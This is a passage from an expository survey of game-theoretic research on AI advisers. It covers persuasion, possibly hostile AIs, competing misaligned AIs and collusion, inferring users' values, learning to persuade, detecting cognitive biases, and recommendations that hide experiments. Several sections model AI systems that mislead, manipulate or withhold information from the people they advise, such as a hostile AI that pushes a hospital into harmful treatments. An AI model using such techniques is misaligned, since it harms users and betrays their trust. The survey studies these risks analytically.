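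The upper limit on her score comes from adding it to the adviser's. If the true answer to a question is "no", their scores add up to exactly 1, because she scores if she guesses "no" and the adviser scores if she guesses "yes". If the true answer is "yes", they add up to 2 or 0. Their total is therefore at most n plus the expected number of true "yes" answers, and every point the adviser can secure for itself lowers her maximum score.

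The adviser can always secure a certain amount with a simple trick. It draws a second list at random from the prior and shows her both lists without telling her which is real. She considers the two equally likely, so she can guess "yes" wherever at least one of them has a "yes". Since the adviser's best rule must earn it at least this much, Yachbes and Tardos could work out the most that remains for her:

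her score with advice ≤ (n + her score without advice) / 2.

In other words, the advice removes at most half of her expected errors. Without advice she gets at least half the answers right, so advice can multiply her score by at most 3/2. The calculation assumes that when several rules are equally good for the adviser, the adviser picks the one that is best for her.

If the facts are independent, she gains nothing, just as with a single question. The adviser then treats each question separately and always tells her just enough to change her guess. If the facts are nearly independent, she gains little.

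She gains when the facts are linked, because one message then affects her beliefs about several questions and the adviser can't adjust each belief separately. In an example with six facts, only six combinations can occur, and she scores 3.1 on average without advice. An adviser that could handle each question separately would get 5.8 "yes" guesses. Because of the links it gets only 5, which is 0.8 fewer, and her score rises by the same 0.8 to 3.9. That is 39/31, or about 1.26, times her score without advice. The largest possible factor is between 1.26 and 1.5, but Yachbes and Tardos don't determine its exact value.

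### An adviser whose loyalty is unknown

So far the human has known what the adviser wants. Fudenberg and Liang (2025), in *Friend or Foe*, dropped this assumption. A designer, such as a hospital, consults an AI without knowing whether it shares the designer's goal or wants the opposite. The hospital's payoff is 1 for treating a patient who needs it, −1 for treating one who doesn't, and 0 for not treating. The AI can't make binding commitments. The hospital controls only which patient attributes it gives the AI, such as diet or the timing of irregular heartbeats, and it doesn't know how these relate to the need for treatment. The AI reports how likely patients with each attribute are to need treatment, and the hospital treats those whose reported chance is at least one half.

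The hospital can check the report against its own records, so a hostile AI's numbers must agree with them, but this limits the AI less than one might hope. Suppose the records show that 40 per cent of patients need treatment, and the hospital gives the AI an attribute that 40 per cent of patients have. In the best case, these are exactly the patients who need treatment. A loyal AI reports this, and the hospital earns 0.4 per patient.

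A hostile AI that knows the same fact can report that nobody with the attribute needs treatment and that two thirds of the others do. Two thirds of 60 per cent is 40 per cent, so the report matches the records. The hospital then treats the 60 per cent who don't need it and earns −0.6.

A rarer attribute limits the damage. If just under 20 per cent of patients have it, the AI can't claim that half of the rest need treatment, because they alone would make up more than 40 per cent of all patients. It can only get the hospital to treat the small group that has the attribute.

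| What the AI receives | Best case, loyal AI | Worst case, hostile AI |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 |
| An attribute of just under 20% of patients | 0.2 | −0.2 |
| An attribute of 40% of patients | 0.4 | −0.6 |

The best choice depends on α, the probability that the AI is hostile. The common attribute yields 0.4 − α on average, and the rare one yields 0.2 − 0.4α. The hospital should use the common one if α is below one third and the rare one if α is between one third and one half. Above one half, it should give the AI nothing. Fudenberg and Liang proved that no other attribute does better in this setting.

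If fewer than a third or more than two thirds of patients need treatment, there is no middle option. Any gain in the best case then brings an equal loss in the worst case, so the hospital should trust the AI fully when α is below one half and not at all when it is above.

The hospital can do better if it also knows something about how strong the evidence from an attribute can be. Suppose 30 per cent of patients need treatment. When α is neither very low nor very high, the best attribute can prove that a patient needs treatment but can never come close to proving that she doesn't. At α = 0.5, Fudenberg and Liang's formula gives an attribute that picks out about 16 per cent of patients. If the AI is loyal, all of them need treatment and the hospital gains 0.16. If the AI is hostile, about 16 per cent of those treated still need it, and the hospital loses only 0.11. Sharing such an attribute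 benefits the hospital on average as long as α is below about 0.71.

These figures combine the best AI with the most useful attribute possible and the worst AI with the most damaging one, so they overstate the stakes in a typical case. The model also covers only a single round of decisions, so it doesn't cover an AI that gives honest reports for a year in order to mislead the hospital later.

### Why a second adviser can help

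A person can also consult two advisers instead of restricting what one sees. In the dose model, suppose both advisers know the right dose and want her to take b more than that. If they report simultaneously, she can take the lower of the two doses they name. When one tells the truth, the other gains nothing by naming a higher dose, because she ignores it, and naming a lower one would move her further from the dose it wants. Honest reporting by both is therefore an equilibrium, which is impossible with either adviser alone. But if the two agree to add b to every report, both get exactly what they want.

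The order of speaking also matters. In *A Model of Expertise*, Krishna and Morgan (2001) let the second adviser hear the first before speaking. If both lean the same way, the second has no reason to correct the first's exaggeration, and consulting both is never better than consulting one. If they lean in opposite directions, consulting both always helps, and a chance for rebuttal can lead them to reveal the whole truth.

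Battaglini (2002) showed in *Multiple Referrals and Multidimensional Cheap Talk* that when a decision has several parts, two advisers can reveal everything they know, however large their biases are. If a patient takes two drugs, for example, one adviser may want her to take more of drug A and the other more of drug B. She asks the first only about B and the second only about A. Each adviser tells the truth because it agrees with her about the dose it can influence. If both wanted her to take more of drug A, neither would be impartial about A.

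### Competition among misaligned AIs

*Emergent Alignment via Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2026) extends this idea to long conversations with any number of AIs, none of which needs to share the user's aims. In its model, each developer commits to a rule for how its AI continues any conversation. The user knows these rules, questions the AIs as well as she can, and takes the best action given her posterior beliefs. The theorems concern equilibria among the developers, who choose the rules.

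Their central condition concerns the AIs as a group. Let u(a, y) be the user's utility when she takes action a in state y, and let U₁ to Uₖ be the utilities of the k AIs, all on a scale from 0 to 1. For some non-negative weights w₁ to wₖ that add up to 1, and some constant d, the condition is

| w₁U₁(a, y) + … + wₖUₖ(a, y) + d − u(a, y) | ≤ ε for every a and y.

So some weighted average of the AIs' utilities must come within ε of hers, though she doesn't need to know the weights. The set of all weighted averages of the AIs' utilities is called their convex hull.

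Collina and colleagues give the example of a doctor who consults several medical AIs. Each AI prefers better treatments but also favours its sponsor's drugs. If one AI's bias adds 0.2 to the value it places on drug A and subtracts 0.2 from the value it places on drug B, and a rival's bias does the reverse, the biases cancel in the average, leaving only the preference for better treatments.

The simplest of the three theorems covers cases where a perfectly aligned AI could get the user to learn her best action. In every equilibrium, she then does at most 2ε worse than she would with that ideal AI.

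To prove this, suppose one of the AIs switches to the ideal AI's rule. The human then learns her best action and takes it, and the outcome is the same whichever AI switched. In equilibrium no AI gains by switching, so each AI's utility is at least as high as in this ideal outcome. The same is therefore true of any weighted average of their utilities. One such average is within ε of the human's own utility, so the equilibrium can be at most 2ε worse for her than the ideal.

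Another theorem covers a less calculating user. In every round she honestly reports how good she expects each action to be, and at the end she usually picks the one that looks best. An ideal AI then only has to teach her roughly how good each action is. This works if her information and the AIs' overlap, so that knowing one makes the other less useful. She loses 2ε plus terms that shrink as the conversation gets longer and her choices get more precise.

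Those terms shrink very slowly. With two actions, the formula requires about 60 trillion rounds to guarantee estimates within 0.1 in 90 per cent of conversations. The theorem therefore gives no guarantee for a chat of ordinary length, though real conversations may converge much faster than this worst-case bound.

The remaining theorem changes the game so that the user tests all the AIs and then uses only the best one, as a company might sign a contract with one provider. She again does at most 2ε worse than with an ideal AI, and this time the result holds however much an ideal AI could teach her. If the equilibrium were much worse for her, at least one AI would gain by offering the ideal rule, because she would then choose that AI.

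This is a large improvement over the single persuader. To choose their best rules, the AIs must predict how she will respond, so they need to know her values. The patient with c = 0.5 lost everything advice could have given her when a lone adviser knew c, but a user with several competing AIs and a small ε has little reason to hide her values.

Several AIs are not enough if each ignores what the others do. Collina and colleagues show this with a judge who thinks a defendant is guilty with probability 2/3. The prosecutor gains only from convictions and the defence lawyer only from acquittals, but their utilities add up to the judge's. Each chooses the reporting rule that would be best for them if the judge heard nobody else. The prosecutor then reveals nothing, because the judge would convict anyway. The defence lawyer says "innocent" for every innocent defendant and for half of the guilty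 ones. When the judge hears "innocent", guilt and innocence are therefore equally likely, and she acquits. Her average utility is 5/3, against 2 if she knew the truth. A prosecutor who considered the defence lawyer's rule would expose the guilty defendants whom the defence lawyer calls innocent.

### Does the hull condition hold?

Collina and colleagues tested the condition with language models. For ETHICS, a collection of short moral scenarios, GPT-4.1-mini stood in for the human and was told to score 1,000 scenarios from 0 to 100 as an everyday person with common sense. The "misaligned" AIs were the same model given 100 rephrased versions of that instruction. For MovieLens, a collection of film ratings, the human utility was the average rating that real people gave each film, and the AIs were again simulated with 100 versions of a prompt.

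With all 100 AIs, the best weighted average had a squared error about 52 per cent lower than the best single AI on ETHICS, and about 71 per cent lower on MovieLens. A simple average did poorly, and on MovieLens it was worse than the best single AI. On American opinion surveys, weighted combinations of nine language models' answers again came closer to individual people's answers than any single model did.

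This is encouraging but doesn't establish the theorems' condition that the error is below ε for every action in every state. The tests measured the average squared error, which can be low even if a weighted average is far off on a few films.

The paper also simulates the game in which the user picks one AI, with up to six AIs and a handful of states and actions. The user never did worse than the theorem allows, and in some cases she did only as well as it guarantees. Much of the benefit usually came from adding a second AI. The simulated AIs calculated their best replies, so the results don't show whether real developers would compete in this way.

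The proofs consider only one AI changing its rule at a time, so they don't cover collusion. In the courtroom example, suppose the two lawyers agree on a joint plan that counts the prosecutor's utility three times as much as the defence lawyer's. They then prefer a conviction in every case and can get it by saying nothing, which puts the judge back at 5/3. If the plan counted both equally, it would serve her perfectly, since their utilities add up to hers. Collusion therefore hurts her when the AIs' weights differ from those that reproduce her utility.

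A distortion that all the AIs share doesn't cancel either. If every AI values treatment 0.2 more than the patient does, so does every weighted average of them. The constant d can offset half the gap, which leaves ε at 0.1 and a possible loss of 0.2, however many AIs she consults. The guarantee doesn't cover shared factual mistakes, because it compares her with someone who has the AIs' information, which may itself be misleading.

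Collina and colleagues also calculate how many AIs would be enough if each AI's utility equalled the user's plus independent random errors that average zero. With two actions and two states, it takes 254 AIs to get ε down to 0.1 with 95 per cent probability. Models that learned from much the same text probably share many of their errors. The ETHICS test could hardly have detected this, because the same model supplied both the AIs' judgements and the human's.

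## Theory: what the AI can infer about values from how the human responds

How much an adviser can learn about a patient's values from her response depends on how likely she thinks she is to be ill after receiving its message. The adviser can therefore treat each message as an experiment on her.

In the treatment problem, a patient takes the treatment when q, her probability of being ill, is at least c. If the adviser knows whether each patient is ill and always tells her, every ill patient moves to q = 1 and accepts, and every healthy patient moves to q = 0 and refuses. Patients with c = 0.3 and c = 0.6 respond in the same way, so the adviser learns nothing about c from their choices, even after a thousand consultations.

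The adviser can learn more by sending a vaguer message. If the prior probability of illness is 0.2, it could say "perhaps" to everyone who is ill and to seven in twelve of the healthy. Two in three patients would hear "perhaps", and their probability of being ill would rise to exactly 0.3. Anyone who accepts has a c of at most 0.3, and anyone who refuses has a higher one.

Testing the patient's threshold this way leaves her worse off than if the adviser had told her everything it knew, in which case she would have lost nothing. If her threshold c and her q are both 0.3, both choices have an expected loss of 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. The other third of patients learn that they are healthy and lose nothing, so the average loss over both messages is 0.14. She would lose the same amount with no advice, so a message that tests whether her threshold is above or below 0.3 doesn't help her if it is exactly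 0.3.

### Informing her against learning from her

The conflict has an exact form if the adviser considers every c between 0 and 1 equally likely. A patient with posterior q then accepts with probability q, because that is the chance that her c lies below q. Her choice is therefore as hard to predict as her illness, and it gives the adviser as many bits about c as she still lacks about the illness. Averaged over messages,

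bits she learns about the illness + bits the adviser learns about c = entropy of her prior.

With a prior of 0.2 there are 0.72 bits to divide. The earlier rule of saying "treat" to all the ill and a quarter of the healthy gives her 0.32 of them and the adviser 0.40. With a prior of 0.5 there is one bit to divide, and the split depends on how often the adviser's yes-or-no verdict is right:

| Verdict is right | She learns about the illness | Adviser learns about c | Her expected loss, averaged over c |
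|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 bits | 1 bit | 0.125 |
| 70% | 0.12 bits | 0.88 bits | 0.105 |
| 90% | 0.53 bits | 0.47 bits | 0.045 |
| 99% | 0.92 bits | 0.08 bits | 0.005 |
| 100% | 1 bit | 0 bits | 0 |

The sum is constant only for an adviser that starts out knowing nothing about c, and only for her first choice. But the last row holds whatever the adviser believes about c. Complete information about the illness makes her choice predictable, so the adviser learns nothing from it.

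This matters less than it first seems, because an adviser that always knows who is ill doesn't need c for this decision. It needs c when it is uncertain itself, or when some other decision depends on the same dread of side effects. An uncertain adviser that honestly shares what it knows will often leave her at an intermediate q, where it can infer her values from her choices without having withheld anything. The conflict is serious for an adviser that knows a lot now and expects to know less later. It could have a reason to withhold information even from someone whose goal it shares. Some values can't be inferred whatever messages the adviser sends, such as how much she would like an option that no advice could get her to try.

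### How many decisions it takes

In *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning*, Laidlaw and Russell (2021) worked out how fast an observer can learn c by watching. They study inverse decision theory, which infers how much a person minds each kind of mistake from decisions she makes under uncertainty. In their main example, an emergency doctor decides whether to treat patients for a heart attack. The observer sees the evidence in each case, calculates q, and looks for the value of q at which the doctor switches from not treating to treating.

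To estimate c to within ε, the observer needs to see at least one case just below c and one just above it. Let p_c be the density of cases around the threshold, so that a new case falls within ε above c with probability at least p_c ε. The chance that m cases all miss that range is at most (1 − p_c ε)^m, which is less than e^(−p_c ε m). The same holds for the range below c. Adding the two chances and keeping the total below δ gives the number of decisions that is enough:

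m ≥ log(2/δ) / (p_c ε).

If the cases are spread evenly between 0 and 1, then p_c is 1, and 369 decisions are enough to estimate c to within 0.01 with 95 per cent confidence. If cases near the threshold are ten times rarer, this takes about 3,690 decisions. Laidlaw and Russell prove that no method can improve on this formula by more than a constant factor. If every case is clear-cut, p_c is 0 and no amount of data is enough. Any method's estimate will then, for some value of c, be off by 0.2 or more at least half the time.

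An adviser has an advantage over this observer because it can influence which probabilities the human ends up with. If it always brings her probability to the midpoint of the range where c may still lie, each answer halves that range, and six answers locate c to within 0.01. But as the range shrinks, she has to decide at probabilities closer and closer to her threshold, where the adviser's message is least useful to her.

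Real people don't use all the evidence they have. Laidlaw and Russell model this with a chooser who picks the best rule from a limited set, such as a doctor who looks only at blood pressure and heart rate. If the observer knows which evidence the chooser ignores, it can recalculate each probability without that evidence, and the same number of decisions is enough. If it doesn't know, it can draw the wrong conclusion. For example, suppose the first of two test results puts the chance of illness at 0.5, and the two together put it at 0.2. A patient who reads only the first result and accepts treatment has shown that her c is at most 0.5, but an adviser that assumes she read both will conclude that c is at most 0.2.

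The observer can often still recover c without knowing what the chooser ignores, but the number of decisions it needs then grows as 1/ε², so halving the error takes four times as many decisions instead of twice as many. The proof also depends on a technical condition, and Laidlaw and Russell give an example in which c cannot be identified without it. They found that if the observer assumes only that the chooser is close to optimal, it cannot identify c even with unlimited data.

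Uncertain cases also make it easier to recognise how someone falls short. To get clear-cut cases wrong, a doctor would have to either slip at random or consistently refuse to treat obvious heart attacks, and neither is realistic. In uncertain cases, a doctor can ignore or overweight particular evidence, which leaves a pattern in their decisions.

The theorems assume that people minimise their expected loss, but experiments in behavioural economics often contradict this. They also assume that the observer knows how likely illness is given the evidence, and that the chooser uses the same probabilities. For an adviser, this last assumption is the hardest to justify.

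### When beliefs look like values

A patient who refuses treatment may dread the side effects, or she may simply doubt that she is ill. To see how far an adviser can tell these apart, let p be her prior, which the adviser no longer knows. Let L be the likelihood ratio of a message, meaning how many times more often the adviser sends it to an ill patient than to a healthy one. Bayes' rule multiplies her odds of being ill by L, so they become L × p/(1−p). She accepts when these odds are at least c/(1−c), which rearranges to

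L × p(1−c) ≥ (1−p)c.

Her choice depends on her prior p and her values c only through the ratio of p(1−c) to (1−p)c. If the adviser tries many messages and finds that she switches at L = 1, it learns that the two products are equal, so c = p. But a patient with c = 0.5 and a prior of 0.5 and one with c = 0.2 and a prior of 0.2 would respond identically to every message, so the adviser cannot identify c from their responses.

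Yet they need different advice. If the chance of illness is 0.3 given the adviser's own evidence, the patient with c = 0.2 should take the treatment and the patient with c = 0.5 should not.

The adviser can separate the two explanations if it later finds out who was ill and her prior matches the true frequency. If one patient in five is ill and she switches at L = 1, then p and c are both 0.2. But if she wrongly believes that half of people with her symptoms are ill, the same switching point means that her c is 0.5, while an adviser that relies on its own count will still estimate it as 0.2.

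The adviser could tell her the true figure. If she accepts it and her c is 0.5, her switching point moves to L = 4, whereas a patient with c = 0.2 who already had the right figure still switches at L = 1. But the statistic is cheap talk, like everything else the adviser says. If her behaviour doesn't change, she may have known the figure already or may not believe it.

*Learning to Design Information* (Li and Lin, 2025) studies the reverse problem, in which the adviser knows what the human values and wants to learn her prior, which may differ from the true frequencies. In one example, a platform sells access to a language model and charges by the amount of text processed. The platform has its own estimate of whether a request will succeed, and it profits whenever the customer goes ahead. To find the customer's prior, it sends a message with a chosen likelihood ratio and sees whether he proceeds.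 It then raises or lowers the ratio, halving the remaining range each time.

So one method assumes that the human's beliefs are known and recovers their values, and the other does the reverse. An adviser that knows neither the beliefs nor the values can't combine the methods, because each needs the other's result to start.

### People who know they are being studied

The halving procedure also assumes that people respond sincerely. But a customer who keeps using the same platform can gain by exaggerating his reluctance, like the patient who says her c is 0.75 when it is 0.5. If he turns down a fairly promising request today, the platform may send him more informative messages for months.

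Li and Lin's remedy is to delay the effect of each response. After recording one response to the test message, the adviser keeps the same rule for a fixed number of rounds and ignores what the human does meanwhile. If the human gives each round 0.9 times the weight of the one before, and payoffs lie between 0 and 1, a delay of 100 rounds limits the total gain from a misleading response to about 0.0002. A misleading response is then worthwhile only if the human loses almost nothing by giving it. That happens only when the human is nearly indifferent, and in that case the response barely distorts the estimate.

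Researchers measure such methods by their regret, the total by which the adviser falls short of one that knew the human's prior from the beginning. Over T rounds, the regret of Li and Lin's adviser grows no faster than the square of log T. Their earlier paper, *Information Design with Unknown Prior* (2024), achieved a log T bound for an adviser that meets a new person each time, so nobody gains by misleading it. The delay doesn't work on a completely patient human, because she values a later benefit as much as an immediate one. Li and Lin prove that, in this case, no method can keep regret from growing in proportion to T.

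These theorems measure the adviser's regret. The platform learns the customer's beliefs so it can persuade him to go ahead more often, and the delay removes one of his few defences.

### Learning to persuade without knowing beliefs or values

Bacchiocchi, Castiglioni and colleagues (2024), in *Online Bayesian Persuasion Without a Clue*, study an adviser that initially knows neither the prior probabilities of the states nor the human's utilities. In each round it announces a rule for choosing messages, sees the state, sends a message and observes what the human does. Their model allows any number of states and actions, and the confound takes the same form as before. The boundary between messages that lead to one action and messages that lead to another depends only on each state's prior probability multiplied by the difference in utility between the two actions in that state.

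The algorithm has three phases. It first counts how often each state occurs and sets aside messages that would come up too rarely to test. In the second phase, it finds the boundaries between messages that lead the human to different actions. To do this, it picks a message, defined by how likely the adviser is to send it in each state, and repeats a rule containing that message until the message comes up and the human acts. It runs this test at well-chosen points to locate the boundaries. In the third phase, it uses the boundaries and the state counts to calculate the best rule for the adviser, updating the counts as it goes.

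The algorithm never separates beliefs from values. Bacchiocchi and colleagues explain that estimating the prior and the utilities separately would be worse, because those estimates would always contain small errors. The algorithm has to find the boundaries exactly, since even a tiny error could make it miss an action the human might take.

An adviser that is only trying to steer someone can therefore ignore the confound, because the products are enough to predict what she will do. The confound is a problem when the adviser is trying to do what is best for her and her beliefs are mistaken, so in this respect an AI needs to know less about a person to manipulate her than to help her.

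This algorithm's regret grows roughly as √T, so the average shortfall per round halves each time the number of rounds quadruples. No method can do better in general. Bacchiocchi and colleagues prove this by constructing two situations that differ only in which of two states is slightly more common. The human responds identically in both, so the adviser can tell them apart only by counting how often each state occurs, which takes many rounds when the difference is small.

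The number of states and actions matters more. The bound on regret contains a factor that equals 6 for two states and two actions, but 184,756 for ten of each. Some growth of this kind is unavoidable. In the hardest cases, the human takes the action the adviser wants only at one particular posterior. Even if the adviser knows the prior, it has to search for that posterior among a number of candidates that grows exponentially with the number of states. Bacchiocchi and colleagues built these cases to be difficult, and ordinary preferences probably have more structure for an adviser to exploit. But without assumptions about that structure, an adviser has no guarantee of learning in a reasonable time how someone will respond to advice about a complicated decision.

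All these methods assume that the human knows the adviser's current rule. *Generalized Principal-Agent Problem with a Learning Agent* (2024) covers a human who doesn't know the rule and uses her past experience with each message to decide how to respond to it. Whether the adviser can commit to a rule then makes no difference, so persuasion and cheap talk become the same game. This setting is closer to how people use a chatbot, but it makes their responses harder to interpret, because a refusal may come from bad experiences with earlier advice.

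### A second source the adviser can't see

People also read other websites and ask their friends. Suppose the patient with c = 0.3 has a home test that comes up positive for 80 per cent of ill people and 20 per cent of healthy ones. The adviser's message leaves her probability of illness at 0.5. If the test is then negative, the probability falls to 0.2 and she refuses. An adviser that doesn't know about the test will conclude that her c is above 0.5.

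*Learning to Persuade Privately Informed Receivers* (Vurankaya and Topcu, 2026) shows how an adviser can allow for a human's outside source of information. The adviser knows the prior and the human's utilities. It observes each state and action, but never what the outside source told her. It sends messages that imply different probabilities for the states and records how often she accepts in each state.

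With the home test, she always refuses if the message leaves her probability of being ill below about 0.10. Between 0.10 and 0.63 she accepts only when the test is positive, which happens in 80 per cent of the rounds in which she is ill and 20 per cent of those in which she is healthy. Above 0.63 she always accepts. The sizes of the jumps in her acceptance rate show how accurate the test is. The algorithm searches for these jumps along a single line of probabilities, so it doesn't need to map every combination of message and outside signal separately.

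In this two-state example, the adviser could also work out c from the jumps, even without knowing it at first. Jumps of 80 and 20 per cent mean that a positive test multiplies her odds by four. The first jump comes at odds of about 0.107, which a positive test raises to 0.43, the odds that correspond to c = 0.3. This works only if the adviser knows her prior and she interprets the test correctly.

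The regret in Vurankaya and Topcu's theorem grows as T^(3/4), so halving the average regret per round takes sixteen times as many rounds, compared with four times as many if regret grew as √T. They don't know whether a better rate is possible. The theorem covers decisions between two actions. Learning takes a manageable number of rounds, but calculating the best rule afterwards can take exponential time. The theorem also assumes that the outside source stays the same throughout, which is plausible for a test kit but less plausible for a patient who keeps reading new things.

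### People who misread their own experience

So far the human has drawn the right conclusions from what she saw. In *From Observation to Intervention*, Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026) ask whether an AI can recognise someone who doesn't. Their user chooses repeatedly among several options, such as painkillers with unknown success rates. In each round she samples a plausible success rate for every option from her current beliefs and picks the option with the highest one. She then updates her beliefs according to how the result seemed to her, but the AI sees only her choices.

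The simplest cognitive bias they consider is a static distortion. A success seems like a success to her with probability u, and a failure seems like a success with probability v, whatever she expected. If u is 0.75 and v is 0.15, a drug that works 60 per cent of the time seems to work 51 per cent of the time, because 0.75 × 0.6 + 0.15 × 0.4 = 0.51. Biechy and colleagues prove that her choices follow exactly the same probabilities as those of an undistorted user who starts with the same beliefs and whose drug works 51 per cent of the time. This holds for any number of rounds, so no method based on choices alone can reliably do better than guessing at telling the two users apart. In simulations, classifiers that saw up to 800 choices per user were right half the time.

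With other numbers, the distortion can reverse the order of the options. If u is 0.3 and v is 0.8, a drug that works 60 per cent of the time seems to work 50 per cent of the time, and one that works 30 per cent of the time seems to work 65 per cent. She will come to favour the worse drug, and an AI that treats her choices as her preferences will recommend it.

The proof depends on the AI not knowing how well the options work. When Biechy and colleagues let a simulated observer see the actual outcomes, it could tell the two users apart. An adviser with good trial data can therefore infer more about a user's values than the theorem suggests. But when only the user can judge an outcome, such as how much pain she is in, there may be no independent record to compare with her choices.

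Confirmation bias works differently, because the distortion depends on what she expects. In Biechy and colleagues' model, successes always register, but the more confident she is in an option, the less often its failures do. They prove that, for some starting beliefs, she has a positive probability of staying with an inferior option forever. In one set of simulations, 1,824 of 4,000 users locked onto an option that worked only half the time, which looks like a strong preference to an outside observer.

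An AI that can interfere with outcomes can detect this kind of bias by making the user's favoured option fail several times in a row. A user without the bias loses confidence and switches, while a user with it gives the failures little weight and keeps choosing the option. If she was confident enough in the option beforehand, her next choice shows whether she has the bias, with an arbitrarily small chance of error. In the simulations, this took 16 rounds when the AI could also force her to keep choosing the option, and 27 when she chose freely. The theorem's guarantee required 260 rounds.

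The same intervention can fail when the distortion is static. If v is 0, failures always register as failures, so forced failures affect distorted and undistorted users the same way. Biechy and colleagues leave open whether an AI could detect confirmation bias by observation alone. They also consider even 16 failures in a row far too disruptive for real use.

### What an adviser can test with words

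An adviser can't make a painkiller fail, so it can't use these interventions. It could falsely report that the drug had failed for other people, but Biechy and colleagues argue that systems should never fabricate outcomes. They recommend low-stakes tests that the user has agreed to, with counter-evidence she can check.

*Bias Detection via Signaling* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2024) presents a test, using only messages, for a related cognitive bias: reluctance to give up one's prior. When the evidence should move a person with this bias from her prior p to a posterior q, she moves only part of the way, to wp + (1−w)q. She updates correctly if w = 0 and never changes her mind if w = 1.

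Suppose the adviser knows that the patient's prior is 0.2 and her c is 0.3. It can test whether w is above or below one half by sending a message that should raise her belief to 0.4. If w were exactly one half, her belief would rise to 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.3, where she is indifferent. So if she accepts the treatment, w is at most one half, and if she refuses, it is at least one half. The adviser can send this message to half of all patients (the 20 in 100 who are ill and 30 of the 80 who are healthy), so it takes two attempts on average to send it. Repeating the test with values other than one half narrows down w.

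Chen and colleagues prove that no choice of messages can do this in fewer attempts on average. They also show where such tests stop working. If w is above 0.875, this patient refuses treatment even when the adviser proves that she is ill, so no message can distinguish a w of 0.9 from a w of 1.

The calculation requires knowing both her prior and c. If the adviser doesn't know c, her refusal at 0.4 could mean that she clings to her prior with c = 0.3, or that she updates perfectly with c = 0.45. Chen and colleagues conjecture that the test becomes impossible when the adviser knows neither her prior nor her utilities, because different kinds of people could respond in opposite ways, and their choices would then carry no information about w. Her acceptance is equally ambiguous if she may just be following the adviser's recommendation.

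## Theory: which choices an adviser can get a human to try

An adviser can learn how good a new option is for people only if somebody chooses it. A system that made the decisions itself could try every option a few times and then keep to the best one, but an adviser has to find a person who is willing to try a new option first. That person is worse off if the option is bad, while most of the benefit of knowing goes to people who choose later.

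Research on this problem is called incentivized exploration. *Exploration and Persuasion* (Slivkins, 2021) describes the standard model. People arrive one at a time, make one choice each and never return. The adviser sees each person's choice and its outcome, but newcomers don't. A newcomer knows the prior, her place in the line, the adviser's rule and the message she gets, and she picks the option with the highest expected payoff for herself. The adviser wants to maximize everyone's total payoff, so it sometimes wants her to try an option for the sake of later people.

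Slivkins shows that the adviser can limit itself to naming an option, because richer messages would not lead to better choices. But the adviser's rule for choosing recommendations must be incentive-compatible, meaning that whenever a person hears a recommendation, following it must be at least as good for her as any other option, given what she can infer from it.

### Getting the second person to try something

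*On Incentivized Exploration beyond Bayesianism and Full-Information* (Chakarov, Cohen and Srebro, 2026) gives an example with two options. Each option pays the same amount every time, but at first nobody knows how much. Option 1's amount is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. Option 2's amount is 1 with probability 0.4 and otherwise 0.

The first person takes option 1, because its expected payoff is 0.5 and that of option 2 is only 0.4. Say it pays r. The adviser now knows r and the second person doesn't. If r is below 0.4, option 2 is the better bet for her, by 0.2 on average. If r is above 0.4, option 2 is the worse bet, by 0.3 on average. Suppose the adviser recommends option 2 in all of the first cases and in a share p of the others. She has no reason to disobey as long as her gain in the first cases covers her loss in the others:

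0.4 × 0.2 ≥ 0.6 × p × 0.3.

So p can be as high as 4/9, and the adviser can recommend option 2 two thirds of the time.

The adviser can do even better by choosing when to experiment, since she gives up less by trying option 2 when r is 0.5 than when r is 0.9. If it recommends option 2 whenever r is below a cutoff just under 0.8, the average r in those cases is just under 0.4, so she still follows the advice. She then tries option 2 about four times out of five.

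In the remaining cases, the adviser waits for the third person. It recommends option 2 to her if r was above 0.8, or if the second person tried option 2 and got 1. She can't tell which of these happened, but on average option 2 is worth about 0.77 to her and option 1 about 0.59, so she follows the recommendation too. After three people, the adviser knows both payoffs, whatever they are, and can recommend the better option from then on.

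Now suppose option 1 is worth between 0.5 and 1. That is always more than the 0.4 that an untried option 2 is worth, so the second person expects to lose by trying option 2 in every case, with no gains to offset the losses. She would refuse. The third person knows this, so she refuses as well, and so does everyone after her. Nobody ever tries option 2, although there is a 40 per cent chance that it is better.

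Slivkins gives the general condition under which an adviser can get someone to try option 2. If the two options' payoffs are independent, option 1 must have some chance of turning out worse than option 2's expected payoff. If the payoffs are related, it depends on whether enough trials of option 1 could make option 2 look better. The adviser cannot succeed, for example, when option 1's payoff carries no information about the difference between the two payoffs.

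### Why telling people everything stops exploration

Suppose the adviser publishes every result. In the first version of the example, r is above 0.4 in 60 per cent of cases, and everyone who sees r then takes option 1 for ever. In 24 per cent of all cases, nobody finds out that option 2 would have yielded 1.

Slivkins proves a similar result for options whose payoffs vary from one trial to the next. If everyone sees all the results, the chance that nobody ever tries option 2 is at least the initial difference between the two expected payoffs, here 0.1. The estimated lead of option 1 changes as results come in, but its expected value stays at 0.1. People try option 2 only once the lead has fallen to zero or below, so the cases in which nobody tries it must contribute at least 0.1 to the average. Since the lead is never more than 1, the probability that nobody tries option 2 must be at least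 0.1.

The expected payoffs in the example show who gains and who loses when the adviser recommends options and keeps the results to itself:

| Person | No advice | Adviser publishes results | Adviser only recommends |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Second | 0.50 | 0.58 | 0.50 |
| Third | 0.50 | 0.63 | 0.59 |
| Fourth and later | 0.50 | 0.63 | 0.70 |

The second person gains nothing from the advice, because the experiment uses up all the benefit the adviser could have given her. With five or more people, the gains to later people outweigh what the second and third give up.

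### Is it acceptable to hide the purpose?

Mansour, Slivkins and Syrgkanis (2015), in *Bayesian Incentive-Compatible Bandit Exploration*, argue that such a scheme is fair, because nobody can expect to do worse by following the advice than by ignoring it. They have medical trials in mind. As far as they know, informed consent requires researchers to tell patients some things about a trial, but not to reveal results while it is running. Researchers avoid revealing them because patients and doctors would start to favour whichever treatment was ahead. Paying people to take part attracts poorer patients and can distort the results.

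The fairness argument compares the scheme with no advice. Compared with an adviser that told her what it knew, the second person loses 0.08. If r was 0.79, the adviser recommends something it expects to give her about half as much as the alternative. Someone who thinks of her adviser like her doctor would probably feel cheated. Slivkins lists some reactions that the model leaves out, including a dislike of being singled out for an experiment and a reluctance to follow recommendations without evidence.

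However, the model assumes that people know the adviser's rule, and so know that some recommendations are experiments, though they can't tell which. In the example, a person who didn't yet know her place in a line of five or more would do better on average by agreeing to the rule than by asking for full disclosure. That is a reasonable defence of hiding results from people who have agreed to it, but it doesn't extend to a chatbot whose users believe that every answer is the best one for them.

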